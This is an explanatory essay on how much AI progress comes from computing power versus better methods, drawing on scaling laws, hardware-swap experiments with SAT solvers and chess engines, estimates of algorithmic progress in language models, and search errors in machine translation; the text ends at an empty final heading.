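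The usual measure, the share of words a system gets wrong, can miss this problem. In a December comparison, Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, report that a version of Whisper and a small NVIDIA model both got about 10% of words wrong on these recordings. But Whisper kept 87.31% of the exact values and the NVIDIA model 78.81%, even though the NVIDIA model ranks higher on the leaderboard's general English tests.

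Increasing the size of speech systems has done least to reduce invented passages. As Whisper grew, it steadily confused similar-sounding words less often, but it still sometimes repeated a phrase in a loop, left out the start or end of a recording, or wrote text unrelated to the sound. Changing how it produced transcripts helped. For instance, if the text was too repetitive, the program tried again with more random choices. Together with a wider search among possible transcripts and better detection of silence, such rules reduced the average error rate on long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%.

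Better training data eliminated one kind of made-up text. Early versions of Whisper often guessed the speaker's name, almost always wrongly, because many transcripts on the internet include names that nobody says aloud. Briefly training the model further on transcripts without these names stopped the guessing.

Larger models can also make invented text harder to notice for a reader who doesn't have the recording. Chen and colleagues gave their networks speech in Afrikaans, Thai and Vietnamese and told them to transcribe it as English. For an Afrikaans sentence about the citizens of Vatican City, the smallest network produced "Alabarkers fan diva", while the 9-billion-parameter one produced "All the birds catch the worm." Volunteers rated the coherence of the English from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.9 for the smallest network to 4.8 for the 9-billion-parameter one.

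## How can one tell whether computing power is the limit?

A system can stop improving because its design is too simple, it has too little data, or its training ended too early. More computing power helps directly in the last case. It helps with a simple design only if engineers use it for a more complex model, and it can only partly make up for missing data.

### Three parts of the error

In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Bottou and Bousquet compare a trained system with the best predictor that could exist for its task. Even that predictor makes some mistakes, because the input does not always determine the answer. Any further error is the system's *excess error*, which they divide by cause:

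excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

*Approximation error* arises because training is limited to models of one design, such as all networks of a certain size. If none of them comes close to the best predictor, some error remains however long training lasts. The hidden Markov model's assumption of independent slices caused this kind of error. *Estimation error* arises because there are only so many training examples, and the model that fits them best is rarely the one that does best on new data. *Optimisation error* remains when training stops before finding the best fit to those examples.

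Reducing one part of the error often increases another. A larger family of models lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. Stopping training early saves time but increases the optimisation error.

Bottou and Bousquet classify learning problems by whether training examples or computing time runs out first. Suppose one team has 10,000 hours of transcribed speech but can process only 2,000 of them before its deadline. More speech would not help this team, but a faster computer would let it train on more of the speech it already has. A second team has only 100 hours and can go through them as often as it likes. It can already make the optimisation error as small as it wants, so it mainly needs more speech. A faster computer would change little unless the team also changed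 its model or training method.

When computing time is limited, the method that fits the training data most exactly may not be the best one. Ordinary gradient descent uses every training example for each adjustment to the model. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model after each example, so each step takes little computation but is imprecise. Bottou and Bousquet found that stochastic methods fit the training data worst but gave the lowest error on new data for a fixed computing time. In their analysis, halving the excess error takes about twice as long with stochastic gradient descent. With ordinary gradient descent, it takes between a little over two and a little over four times as long, depending on the problem. They analysed much simpler models than deep networks, but the result shows that the benefit of a faster computer depends on the training method.

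### A scaling law with a floor

Researchers have estimated the size of similar parts for large language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next *token* of a text, which is a word or part of a word. The usual scaling law is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to choosing among about 12.6 equally likely tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the term E to the unpredictability of language itself, A/N^a to the model being too small, and B/D^b to too little data.

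The last two terms roughly match approximation and estimation error, but the data term also includes some optimisation error. This is because the law applies to training that uses each token only once, so more data also means more training steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this law in 2022 to the results of more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered many of these results from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The program that estimated the constants had stopped too early, which is itself a case of optimisation error. Its constants implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter would be best, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own large model. The new constants agree with the figure of 20:

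L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.357 and the data term is 0.356. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the table below can also show how the amount of computation changes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
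|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1× | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 10× | 2.333 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 100× | 2.245 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | Unlimited | 2.173 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100× | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000× | 1.955 |

With the data fixed, the first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.197 and the next by only 0.088. However large the model, the loss stays above E + B/D^b, which is 2.173 here. But a hundredfold increase in compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, brings the loss to 2.131, below that limit. Raising both N and D a hundredfold brings it to 1.955. Someone who tried only larger models would see the curve flatten and could easily conclude, wrongly, that computing power had stopped mattering.

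The example is also outside the range where the formula is reliable. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens has only 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter because their losses were far too high for the formula to fit. With ordinary training, the real loss of the 100-billion-parameter model would probably be above 2.245.

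The formula also treats model size and data as separate, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of five sizes on four amounts of text, which was repeated during training. Larger models gained more from additional text. The researchers then used the results from the three smaller amounts of text to fit a formula in which size and data interact, and used it to predict the losses for the largest amount. Its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the usual formula.

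Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the usual law also cannot represent overfitting. Because the law does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, it predicts poorly once developers run out of new text.

### More computing power with the same data

Training text could run out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the compute spent on *pre-training*, the long first stage of training on general text, grows fourfold. The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but beyond that the gains from more compute shrank quickly.

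Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much new text repeated text is worth. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that the value of further passes approaches a ceiling. Their fitted formula implies that, for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, endless repetition is worth about four times the original text in new tokens. Extrapolated to a model with 3 billion parameters, the formula gives only about twice the original text. So larger models, which need more text, also benefit less from repeating it.

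Repetition can even make a model worse. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 16 passes over the data and found that overfitting grew with the number of passes, and faster in larger models. In its simplest form, their scaling law adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = P × (number of repeated passes) × (parameters / unique tokens)

P is a constant fitted to the results. The team then trained the models that different scaling laws recommended for a dataset of 500 million unique tokens. They measured *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, so lower is better. With a certain amount of compute, the older law recommended 390 million parameters and eight passes, which gave a perplexity of 18.95. With twice the compute, it recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the perplexity rose to 20.44. The full version of the new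 law recommended larger models and fewer passes, and the same doubling of compute lowered the perplexity from 18.48 to 17.73.

### How far better methods lower the floor

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing power. They first followed the standard practice of making more passes over the data and training larger models. Too many passes raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this approach was 3.75. From these results alone, one would conclude that data was the bottleneck and that more computing power would not help.

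They then increased the *weight decay*, a standard setting that pulls the model's weights slightly towards zero at every step and so makes it harder to memorise the training text. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes tuned for each size, larger models were always better. The losses followed this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

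L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The estimated floor for a single model of unlimited size was therefore about 3.43. Next they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called *ensembling*. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models did better than that floor. One explanation is that separately trained models learn different useful patterns from the text.

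| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 (extrapolated) |

The team estimates that standard training would need about 5.2 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure rests on several extrapolations, each built on the one before. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as standard training would with about 3.75 times as much text. Ensembles take more computing power to use because every model has to process every request. But when the team trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, the single model kept 83% of the improvement.

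Other groups have since lowered the loss further, but their results are not directly comparable because they used different texts and baselines. Xu and colleagues used masked-input training, which also trains the model on copies of the text with random gaps. Added to strong weight decay, it helped as much as having about 1.3 times the text would. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a model during training, each also learning from the one before, and combined their predictions. With 100 million tokens, they matched an ordinary ensemble's result after 56 passes instead of 256. With 960 passes, they did as well as a standard reference recipe would with about 12.9 times the text. Their ordinary ensemble already did as well as that recipe would with ten times the text, so most of the gain came from methods that others had introduced.

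Computing power can also produce new training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues had a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times. The gain levelled off at the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much real text. It rose to 1.80 times when they instead inserted explanations, written by the model, that linked the parts of each document. The model had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the gain may have come from that outside knowledge, though the researchers argue that this doesn't explain all of it.

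Even an apparently minor setting can change the lowest loss a model reaches on a fixed amount of data. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 1 billion tokens and varied the *batch size*, the amount of text the program processes before each time it adjusts the weights. Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124, reached after eight passes, to 2.977, reached after 20. Dividing the text into new sequences on every pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary lowered it further, to 2.946, after 32 passes. Each improvement let the model benefit from more passes, and therefore from more computing power.

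Smaller batches slow training down, because the steps must run one after another and each step gives the processors less to do at once. Min extrapolates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens could take more than 20 years. More processors can shorten each step, but only up to a point. A team training this way could have plenty of processors and text and still be limited by time. Min also found that under the same deadline, small batches on fewer processors could produce a better model than large batches on more processors.

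In all these experiments, then, the method caused the plateau. With the first recipe Kim and colleagues tried, making the model larger eventually raised the loss, but the same increase in size lowered it when they used stronger weight decay. The task may still have a minimum loss that no method can get below. When Kim and colleagues extrapolated their three methods to unlimited text, all of them reached a loss between 1.89 and 1.96, which may be close to the unpredictability of the text itself. If so, the better methods removed almost a third of the avoidable loss at 200 million tokens.

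These experiments used at most a few billion tokens of text, while developers train leading models on trillions. Some evidence comes from a larger model, an existing one with 3 billion parameters that Kim and colleagues trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Under the original settings, it averaged 30.6% on three mathematics tests. With smaller batches, repeated passes over the text and an ensemble of eight models, the average was 40.6%, slightly better than the 39.2% reached under the original settings with 73 billion tokens.

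### Four practical tests

One test is to increase computing power while keeping the data fixed, first by training the same model for longer and then by training a larger one. If longer training lowers the error on new data, the system had some optimisation error. If a larger model lowers it, the old one was too small. In either case, computing power was at least part of the limit. If neither helps, something else is the limit for this method, but the tester should adjust settings such as weight decay and batch size before accepting that result. Kim and colleagues would have got the wrong answer if they had left weight decay at its usual value.

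One test is to increase only the amount of data. Collecting more data for a test is expensive, so testers usually train the model on a quarter, half and all of the data they have and plot the error, as researchers have done for speech. If the error is still falling steeply at the end of this *learning curve*, more data would probably help. A flat curve means that more data of the same kind will not help this model, though it might help a larger one. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), Ng recommends also plotting the error on the training data, which usually rises as the dataset grows because a larger dataset is harder to memorise. If this training error is already above the target, more data alone will almost certainly not be enough.

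**One can check how well the system fits its training data.** Ng compares the system's error on that data with the lowest error that seems possible, which one can estimate for speech from the error rate of human transcribers. He also measures the error on new data from the same source and on data from the setting where people will use the system. The examples below are based on his, and the first is about speech recognition.

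| Lowest possible error | Training data | New data, same source | New data, actual use | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 15% | 30% | not measured | Too little data |
| About 0% | 10% | 11% | 12% | Model too small or not trained enough |
| About 0% | 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Wrong kind of data |
| About 0% | 10% | 11% | 20% | Poor fit and wrong kind of data |

The 15% error of the recogniser in the first row on its own training data is close to the best any system could achieve on recordings that noisy. A larger model could remove at most one percentage point of that error, while narrowing the gap between 15% and 30% requires more recordings or stronger measures against overfitting. For the system in the second row, the natural next step is a larger model or longer training, both of which take computing power. The third row could describe a recogniser that learned from speech in quiet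 rooms and has to work in cars. It needs recordings with engine and road noise, which a faster computer cannot provide.

Min's experiment is an example of this check. Late in training, the model trained with large batches had a lower loss on its training text than the one trained with small batches, but a higher loss on new text. The large-batch model was overfitting, so more passes of the same kind would not have helped. The check is less useful for a language model that is trained on each token only once. Each token is new to the model when its loss is measured, so there is little gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text. The tester has to compare models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data instead.

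**One test is whether the model scores its wrong answer above the correct one.** For a recogniser, the tester compares the score of the correct transcript with that of the transcript the program returned, which separates search errors from model errors. Ng recommends doing this for every mistake on a set of test recordings and counting each kind. If most are search errors, more computing power for each answer should help. If 95% are model errors, even a perfect search could remove only about 5% of the mistakes. The tester then has to improve how the model scores transcripts, and the other three tests can show whether that takes a larger model, longer training or more data. The same comparison works for a translation program, or for a system that picks the best of many sampled answers, as long as the tester knows a correct answer.

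## How much of AI's progress has come from computing power and how much from better methods?

The most direct way to separate the effects of computing power and better methods is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Researchers have done this with logic solvers and chess programs. For large language models, they rely mostly on statistical analysis and on experiments with models far smaller than the ones people use.

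### Old and new logic solvers

A *SAT solver* takes a logical formula with many variables, each either true or false, and looks for values that make the formula true. If no such values exist, it tries to prove that there are none. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

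| Solver | Problems solved, 1999 computer | Problems solved, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers solved 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers solved 80 on the new one. Each group as a whole solved 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one of its members solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better methods had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

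The averages do not establish a definite share for either the computer or the solvers, though. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems, and new solvers on the new computer solved 191, an increase of 138. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41. The other 70 were added only when both changed. The new computer therefore accounts for 97 problems, or 70% of the increase, if its effect is measured with the new solvers, but only 27, or 20%, if it is measured with the old ones.

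The test probably favoured software. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers have since used these problems to tune their solvers. Each solver also ran on a single processor core with 512 megabytes of memory, so the new computer's other cores and most of its memory went unused.

### Old and new chess programs

IBM's Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips when it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Hippke estimated that a desktop computer from 1994 running Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played as well as Kasparov. He based this on a test in which he slowed the program down by limiting how many positions it could examine.

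Hippke tried the opposite swap in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern computer, so the gap was too wide to measure. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running the program.

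Eight times as much computing power raised the rating of the chess program Stockfish 3 by 189 points. Stockfish 13 was 379 points above Stockfish 3 on one rating list and 631 points above it in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke attributed 30 to 50% of the progress to computing power. That estimate is too high because both gaps were measured on equal hardware and therefore exclude the gain from faster processors. Adding the 189 points brings the total progress to 568 or 820 points, which makes computing power's share 33% or 23%. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

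In chess, the answer depends on the level of play. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used Hippke's data to compare hardware and software in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay on AI forecasting, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A modern program could win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would make the winner's computing more than 1,000 times cheaper. By this measure, hardware contributed more. But at the 2015 level of play, software looks far more important, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any computer.

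### Why speed helps a chess program more than a speech recogniser

A chess program tries moves and replies several turns ahead, then scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, such as a piece count. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead gives 10,000 positions and looking six ahead gives a million. A faster computer can therefore look a little further in the same time.

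The extra depth makes up for faults in the formula. Suppose a capture wins a knight but loses the queen two turns later. A program that stops right after the capture counts an extra knight and rates the move highly, while one that searches two turns further counts a missing queen and rejects it. The rules of chess determine exactly which positions can follow, so the deeper search adds reliable information.

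A speech recogniser of the 1990s had no such rules. Most of its mistakes were model errors, which a longer search could not correct, so running the same program on a faster machine hardly improved its accuracy.

A faster computer may not help much even when a program's only problem is search. Any answer a SAT solver finds is correct, so unless it crashes or runs out of memory, it fails only by running out of time. Yet on a computer twenty years newer, the solver Grasp solved only three more problems, while another solver, siege, solved 56 more. One possible reason for Grasp's small gain is that the work can double with each extra variable, in which case a computer 100 times faster can handle only six or seven more variables. Better methods can avoid large parts of the search.

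### Shares of improvement in five fields

Swap experiments need old programs that still run, which many fields lack. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) instead uses records of performance and computing power from five fields. It fits a straight line to each set of results, with computing power on a logarithmic scale, and calculates how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

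| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation the line accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points higher | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error 0.30 to 0.36 °F lower | 73 to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points higher, out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

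These percentages measure how closely performance follows computing power, not how much of the improvement computing power caused. Methods improved over the same years, and because the line is based only on computing power, it also includes the effect of better methods. For example, faster computers might add 20 Elo points a year to a game program's rating, and better methods another 20. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the ratings lie exactly on a line, and computing power "explains" 100% of the variation even though it caused only half of the improvement.

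Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. The US weather agency, for example, can let a forecast calculation that normally takes one hour run for two, to check whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for as much of the improvement as the line implies.

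Chess allows a rough check. The programs improved by 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year, or tenfold in about seven years. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, computing power would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points. Deep Blue's designers had estimated 200 points when they planned their hardware, which gives 28 points a year, or three quarters of the improvement. Even that share is much larger than in Hippke's comparison of the years after 2013. Part of the difference arises because extra computing power adds fewer points as programs get stronger.

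The evidence for protein folding and oil is much weaker. The researchers could estimate computing power for only five of about 200 papers on protein folding, and two of those described versions of AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods. The oil result covers only one company, because the researchers had too few data points for two others and distrusted the figures of a fourth. They also removed the general trend over time before calculating the 85%, so it applies only to the remaining variation.

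### How fast the compute for a language model falls

With language models, researchers usually measure how much less training compute a new method needs to reach the same quality. If the old method takes ten units of compute and the new one takes two, the *compute-equivalent gain* is five.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated this gain for a whole decade in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected the published results of 230 models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date. With size and amount of data held equal, the effect of the date measures progress in methods. They found that the compute needed for a given loss fell by about two-thirds a year, halving every eight months.

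From 2012 to 2023, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods, while the compute that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. Counted in factors of ten, methods would then account for nearly 40% of the progress. Other estimates of the yearly gain are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold a year calculated from the prices of open models.

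The weak point is again that compute and methods rose together. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, but the richest laboratories may well have both the most compute and the best methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by one of Ho's team at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes Parker Whitfill's objection that this could make the true rate as much as nine times slower. Even without that problem, the 95% interval is very wide, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

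The formula also gives a new method the same benefit at every scale. The most important new method of the decade was the *transformer*, a neural network that lets every token in a passage draw directly on all the earlier ones. It replaced networks such as the *LSTM* (long short-term memory), which read one token at a time and keep a running summary. Ho's team estimated the transformer's gain at about sevenfold, or 20% of all progress in methods on a logarithmic scale, but said this could be too low if the transformer had also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

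### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All the post-LSTM changes they tested, including the transformer itself, cut it by a factor of 7.9 when combined, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for better training text, better ways of dividing text into tokens and one further design change raised the total to about 76.

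A gain of 76 is nowhere near 22,000, so they tested whether the gain grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute C:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so ten times the compute removed about 14% of the avoidable loss for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

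Most of the other improvements instead save a similar proportion of compute at any scale. A transformer without four standard improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

Better rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more text save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A rule published in 2020 put most of any extra compute into a larger model. For 10²² operations, it gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, while the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. At 10¹⁸ operations, the two rules differ by less than a factor of two in both numbers, so switching to the later rule saves little. The much larger saving in large runs assumes that developers had followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

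Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Change since the LSTM | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| All together | 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the methods together might give only about a 20-fold gain, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that the researchers attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

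These results make it hard to divide the credit between computing power and methods. The transformer would have brought little gain if researchers had kept training small models, and much of the extra compute would have been wasted if they had kept using the LSTM. The large gain requires both, just as only new solvers on the new computer could solve the 70 logic problems. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu suggested that every method has a range within which more compute helps, and that new methods are valuable largely because they extend this range.

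The rate of progress even depends on which old method serves as the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only some parts of the network for each token. They assume that this design halves the compute needed at every scale, and that each new model uses more compute than the last but no new methods. Methods then seem to improve by 63% a year if the models are compared with LSTMs. If the same models are compared with ordinary transformers, the rate of improvement is zero, because the gain is always twofold.

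Mixture of experts may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its gain keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7 at 10²² operations in one study and 20 at only 10²⁰ in the other, so its size is uncertain. If either study is right, the part of progress that depends on scale is larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

The 3,360 figure is rough. The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ operations, and the estimate extrapolates from them by more than four orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be 485 or 35,860. The transformer and the better balance would still account for most of the total. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning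 how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether a better model design changes the slope of the scaling curve. Hestness's team at Baidu found that it does not, but Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, which supports Gundlach and colleagues.

### Estimates from 2026

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro that were corrected for guessing. They treated each model's performance as the sum of the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. They measured performance as the *log-odds* of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), because raising a score from 90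 to 95% is harder than raising it from 50 to 55%.

The best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. The formula divides the improvement as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute, about 5,000 times as much | +2.9 |
| Methods that all developers share | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
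| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The −1.3 is a reason for caution. In log-odds, Llama 2 70B did about 0.9 better than the formula predicts from its compute, release period and developer, while GPT-4.5 did about 0.5 worse. The formula adds 0.79 to every model's log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, but the researchers found an increase of 0.47 when they looked only at the larger models of major developers. At that rate, compute would have added 1.7 rather than 2.9, which is still most of the improvement. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, though compute remained the main factor when the researchers left out all models with such estimates.

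These results are consistent with the transformer being important. Almost all language models of those years were already transformers, so the growing benefit of the switch from LSTMs appears in the results as a benefit of compute.

Methods mattered far more for small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% had taken about 10²³ operations to train. By the end of the period, a model trained with a fiftieth of that compute scored slightly higher. Because compute fell, all of this progress came from methods, about half from methods that all developers share and half from methods specific to particular developers. Even within one company, some models used their compute about 40 times as efficiently as others.

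"Methods" in these estimates include better training text, which may account for most of their contribution. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined published model-building recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newest recipe gave 3.7.

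The gains from the newest text and the newest recipe overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but using both gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar overlap when they combined several improvements.

The balance could be different in large models. Patel and Han point out that many changes to training methods keep long training runs stable or allow the use of more processors, which does not help a small model. Careful selection of text may matter less for large models, because they can learn from text that would only hinder a small one. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the text helped when compute was limited but stopped being worthwhile when there was enough of it.

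Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year for the total rate of progress, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. One difficulty is that some of the better training text comes from other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Most estimates would count this as a more than thirtyfold gain from better methods, but DistilBERT could not have existed without the compute used to train BERT.

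## Does letting a trained model compute for longer make its answer right?

A trained model's weights do not change while it answers a question, so extra computing at that stage can only improve the answer in other ways, such as through a more thorough search. In machine translation, a more thorough search can make translations worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that always finds the translation a model scores highest, and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For more than half of them, the highest-scoring translation contained no words.

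| Search | BLEU score | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU is a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one written by a person. The search that made no search errors had by far the worst BLEU score.

### Why a less thorough search translated better

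A translation model writes one token at a time and finishes with an end marker. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and a translation's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each probability is below 1, so every extra token lowers the score. An empty translation contains only the end marker, so its score is a single probability.

Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of only 0.001 at the start of a sentence, so an empty translation scores 0.001. If the model gives each token of a good translation 0.6 on average, a good translation of five tokens scores 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, which is higher than the empty one, but a good translation of 20 tokens scores only 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. Stahlberg and Byrne also saw this effect of length, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens, the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty.

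Beam search usually misses the empty translation. With a beam of ten, the program keeps only the ten most likely first tokens, and the end marker is rarely one of them. The program drops the empty translation at the first step, even though the full translation would score lower, so a search error hides a model error. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of ten and only reduced the share of sentences with search errors from 57.7% to 53.6%. Larger beams also lowered the BLEU score, because the translations became too short.

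On about half of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne made the exact search return a translation as long as the one beam search had found. Both searches then scored 37.0, so the extra search did not raise the score even when it could not return empty translations. A better model helped more, as the share of empty translations fell from 51.8% to 25.8% with a larger transformer.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute the problem to the goal of the search, because the single most probable translation can still be very improbable. In the example above, a program that chose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities would write an empty translation only once in 1,000 sentences. The model may therefore be much better than its highest-scoring output suggests.

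Thorough search is harmless on some tasks. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, tested models that inflect words in 90 languages, for example by turning the German *Bruder* into the plural *Brüder*. An inflected word nearly always has one right form, whereas a sentence has many good translations that share the probability. Their transformer's highest-scoring output was never empty, and exact search barely raised its accuracy, from 90.34% with a single candidate to 90.37%. Too little training data may also cause empty outputs. For Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, another model's highest-scoring output was empty for 81% of the test words.

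### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

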